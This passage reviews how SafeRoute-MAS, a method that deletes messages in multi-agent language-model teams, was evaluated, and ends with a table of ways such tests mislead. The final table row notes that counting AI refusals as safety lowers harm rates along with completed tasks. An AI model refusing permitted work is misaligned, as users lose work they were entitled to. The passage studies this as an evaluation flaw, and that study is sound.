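SafeRoute-MAS corrected 96 more answers than it made wrong, a net gain of 1.80 percentage points over 5,328 answers (95% interval 1.13 to 2.52). It deleted a message in 43.5% of teams, and about 2.9% of those deletions were harmful, with an upper limit of 3.61%. Xue and colleagues calculated that limit by resampling whole problems instead of single teams, because the four or so teams working on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

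Deleting the least confident agent's message was almost exactly as accurate as SafeRoute-MAS, with a difference of 0.06 points (interval −0.53 to 0.66). But this rule spoiled 112 answers, compared with 68 for SafeRoute-MAS, and its upper limit of 6.14% did not meet the standard. Accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer SafeRoute-MAS to this much simpler rule. Two other simple rules met the standard, as SafeRoute-MAS did.

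Deleting messages at random gained 0.87 points, almost half of the total gain, so the method's choice of which messages to delete accounts for only about 0.93 points.

The more baselines a method is compared with, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by luck. Xue and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/3, the next below 5%/2 and the last below 5%. Once one fails, the remaining comparisons also count as not significant. For example, p-values of 1%, 3% and 4% would all pass an uncorrected 5% test, but only the first passes the Holm procedure, because 3% is above 2.5%. After this correction, SafeRoute-MAS was significantly more accurate than only two of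 the simple rules, random deletion and deleting the minority answer.

A breakdown by benchmark weakens the result further. Biology questions from LAB-Bench accounted for 88 of the 96 net rescues. On the other four benchmarks combined, the gain was 0.17 points, with an interval that includes zero. The method was also least safe on LAB-Bench, where the upper bound on harmful deletions was 6.79%, above the 5% limit.

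Xue and colleagues then repeated part of the test live, using the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, on another provider's servers. For each of 458 teams in which a revised version of the method would delete a message, they ran the integrator five times with the message and five times without it. Deleting the message lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. When the results were weighted to match the full set of teams, the estimated gain was 0.94 points, with an interval from −1.31 to 3.50, so the live test did not confirm a benefit.

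The likely reason is that many of the stored outcomes were not repeatable, which matters for any test built on stored runs. In 88 of the live cases, the dataset had recorded that deleting the message rescued or spoiled the answer. Only 13 of those effects had the same direction in most of the repeated runs. The other 75 may have been due to random variation or the change of servers, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Sealing the test data kept the researchers from fitting their method to it but did not solve this problem.

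Xue and colleagues responded with a stricter rule for deployment. Before deleting any messages, an operator would have to test the method on the live system, checking accuracy overall and harmful deletions both overall and in each subgroup. Every subgroup needs at least 59 independent problems, the smallest number for which zero failures gives an upper limit below 5% (1 − 0.05^(1/59) = 4.95%). Only 2 of 11 subgroups passed, so the rule would have kept every message. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the rule after seeing the live results and that it needs a fresh test.

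### How a test can mislead

| Problem | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The selector's own risk score measures harm | The risk score falls, but the number of harmful runs in the logs does not |
| Somebody chose the definition of harm afterwards | The effect changes sharply when counted per attempt, per request or per agent |
| The judge favours some agents | The ranking changes with a judge from another provider |
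| The baselines are too weak | The gain shrinks against random teams with the same size and roles |
| Selection and test data overlap | The gain shrinks on new requests or a new kind of attack |
| The "perfect" selector benefits from luck | Its result changes when the same agents run again |
| There are too few runs | The interval for the difference in harm includes zero |
| There are many comparisons | The significant differences disappear after a correction such as Holm's |
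| One type of task supplies the gain | The gain disappears when that type is left out |
| Stored outcomes are not repeatable | Rescued and spoiled answers change places in live runs |
| Refusals count as safety | The harm rate and the number of completed tasks fall together |
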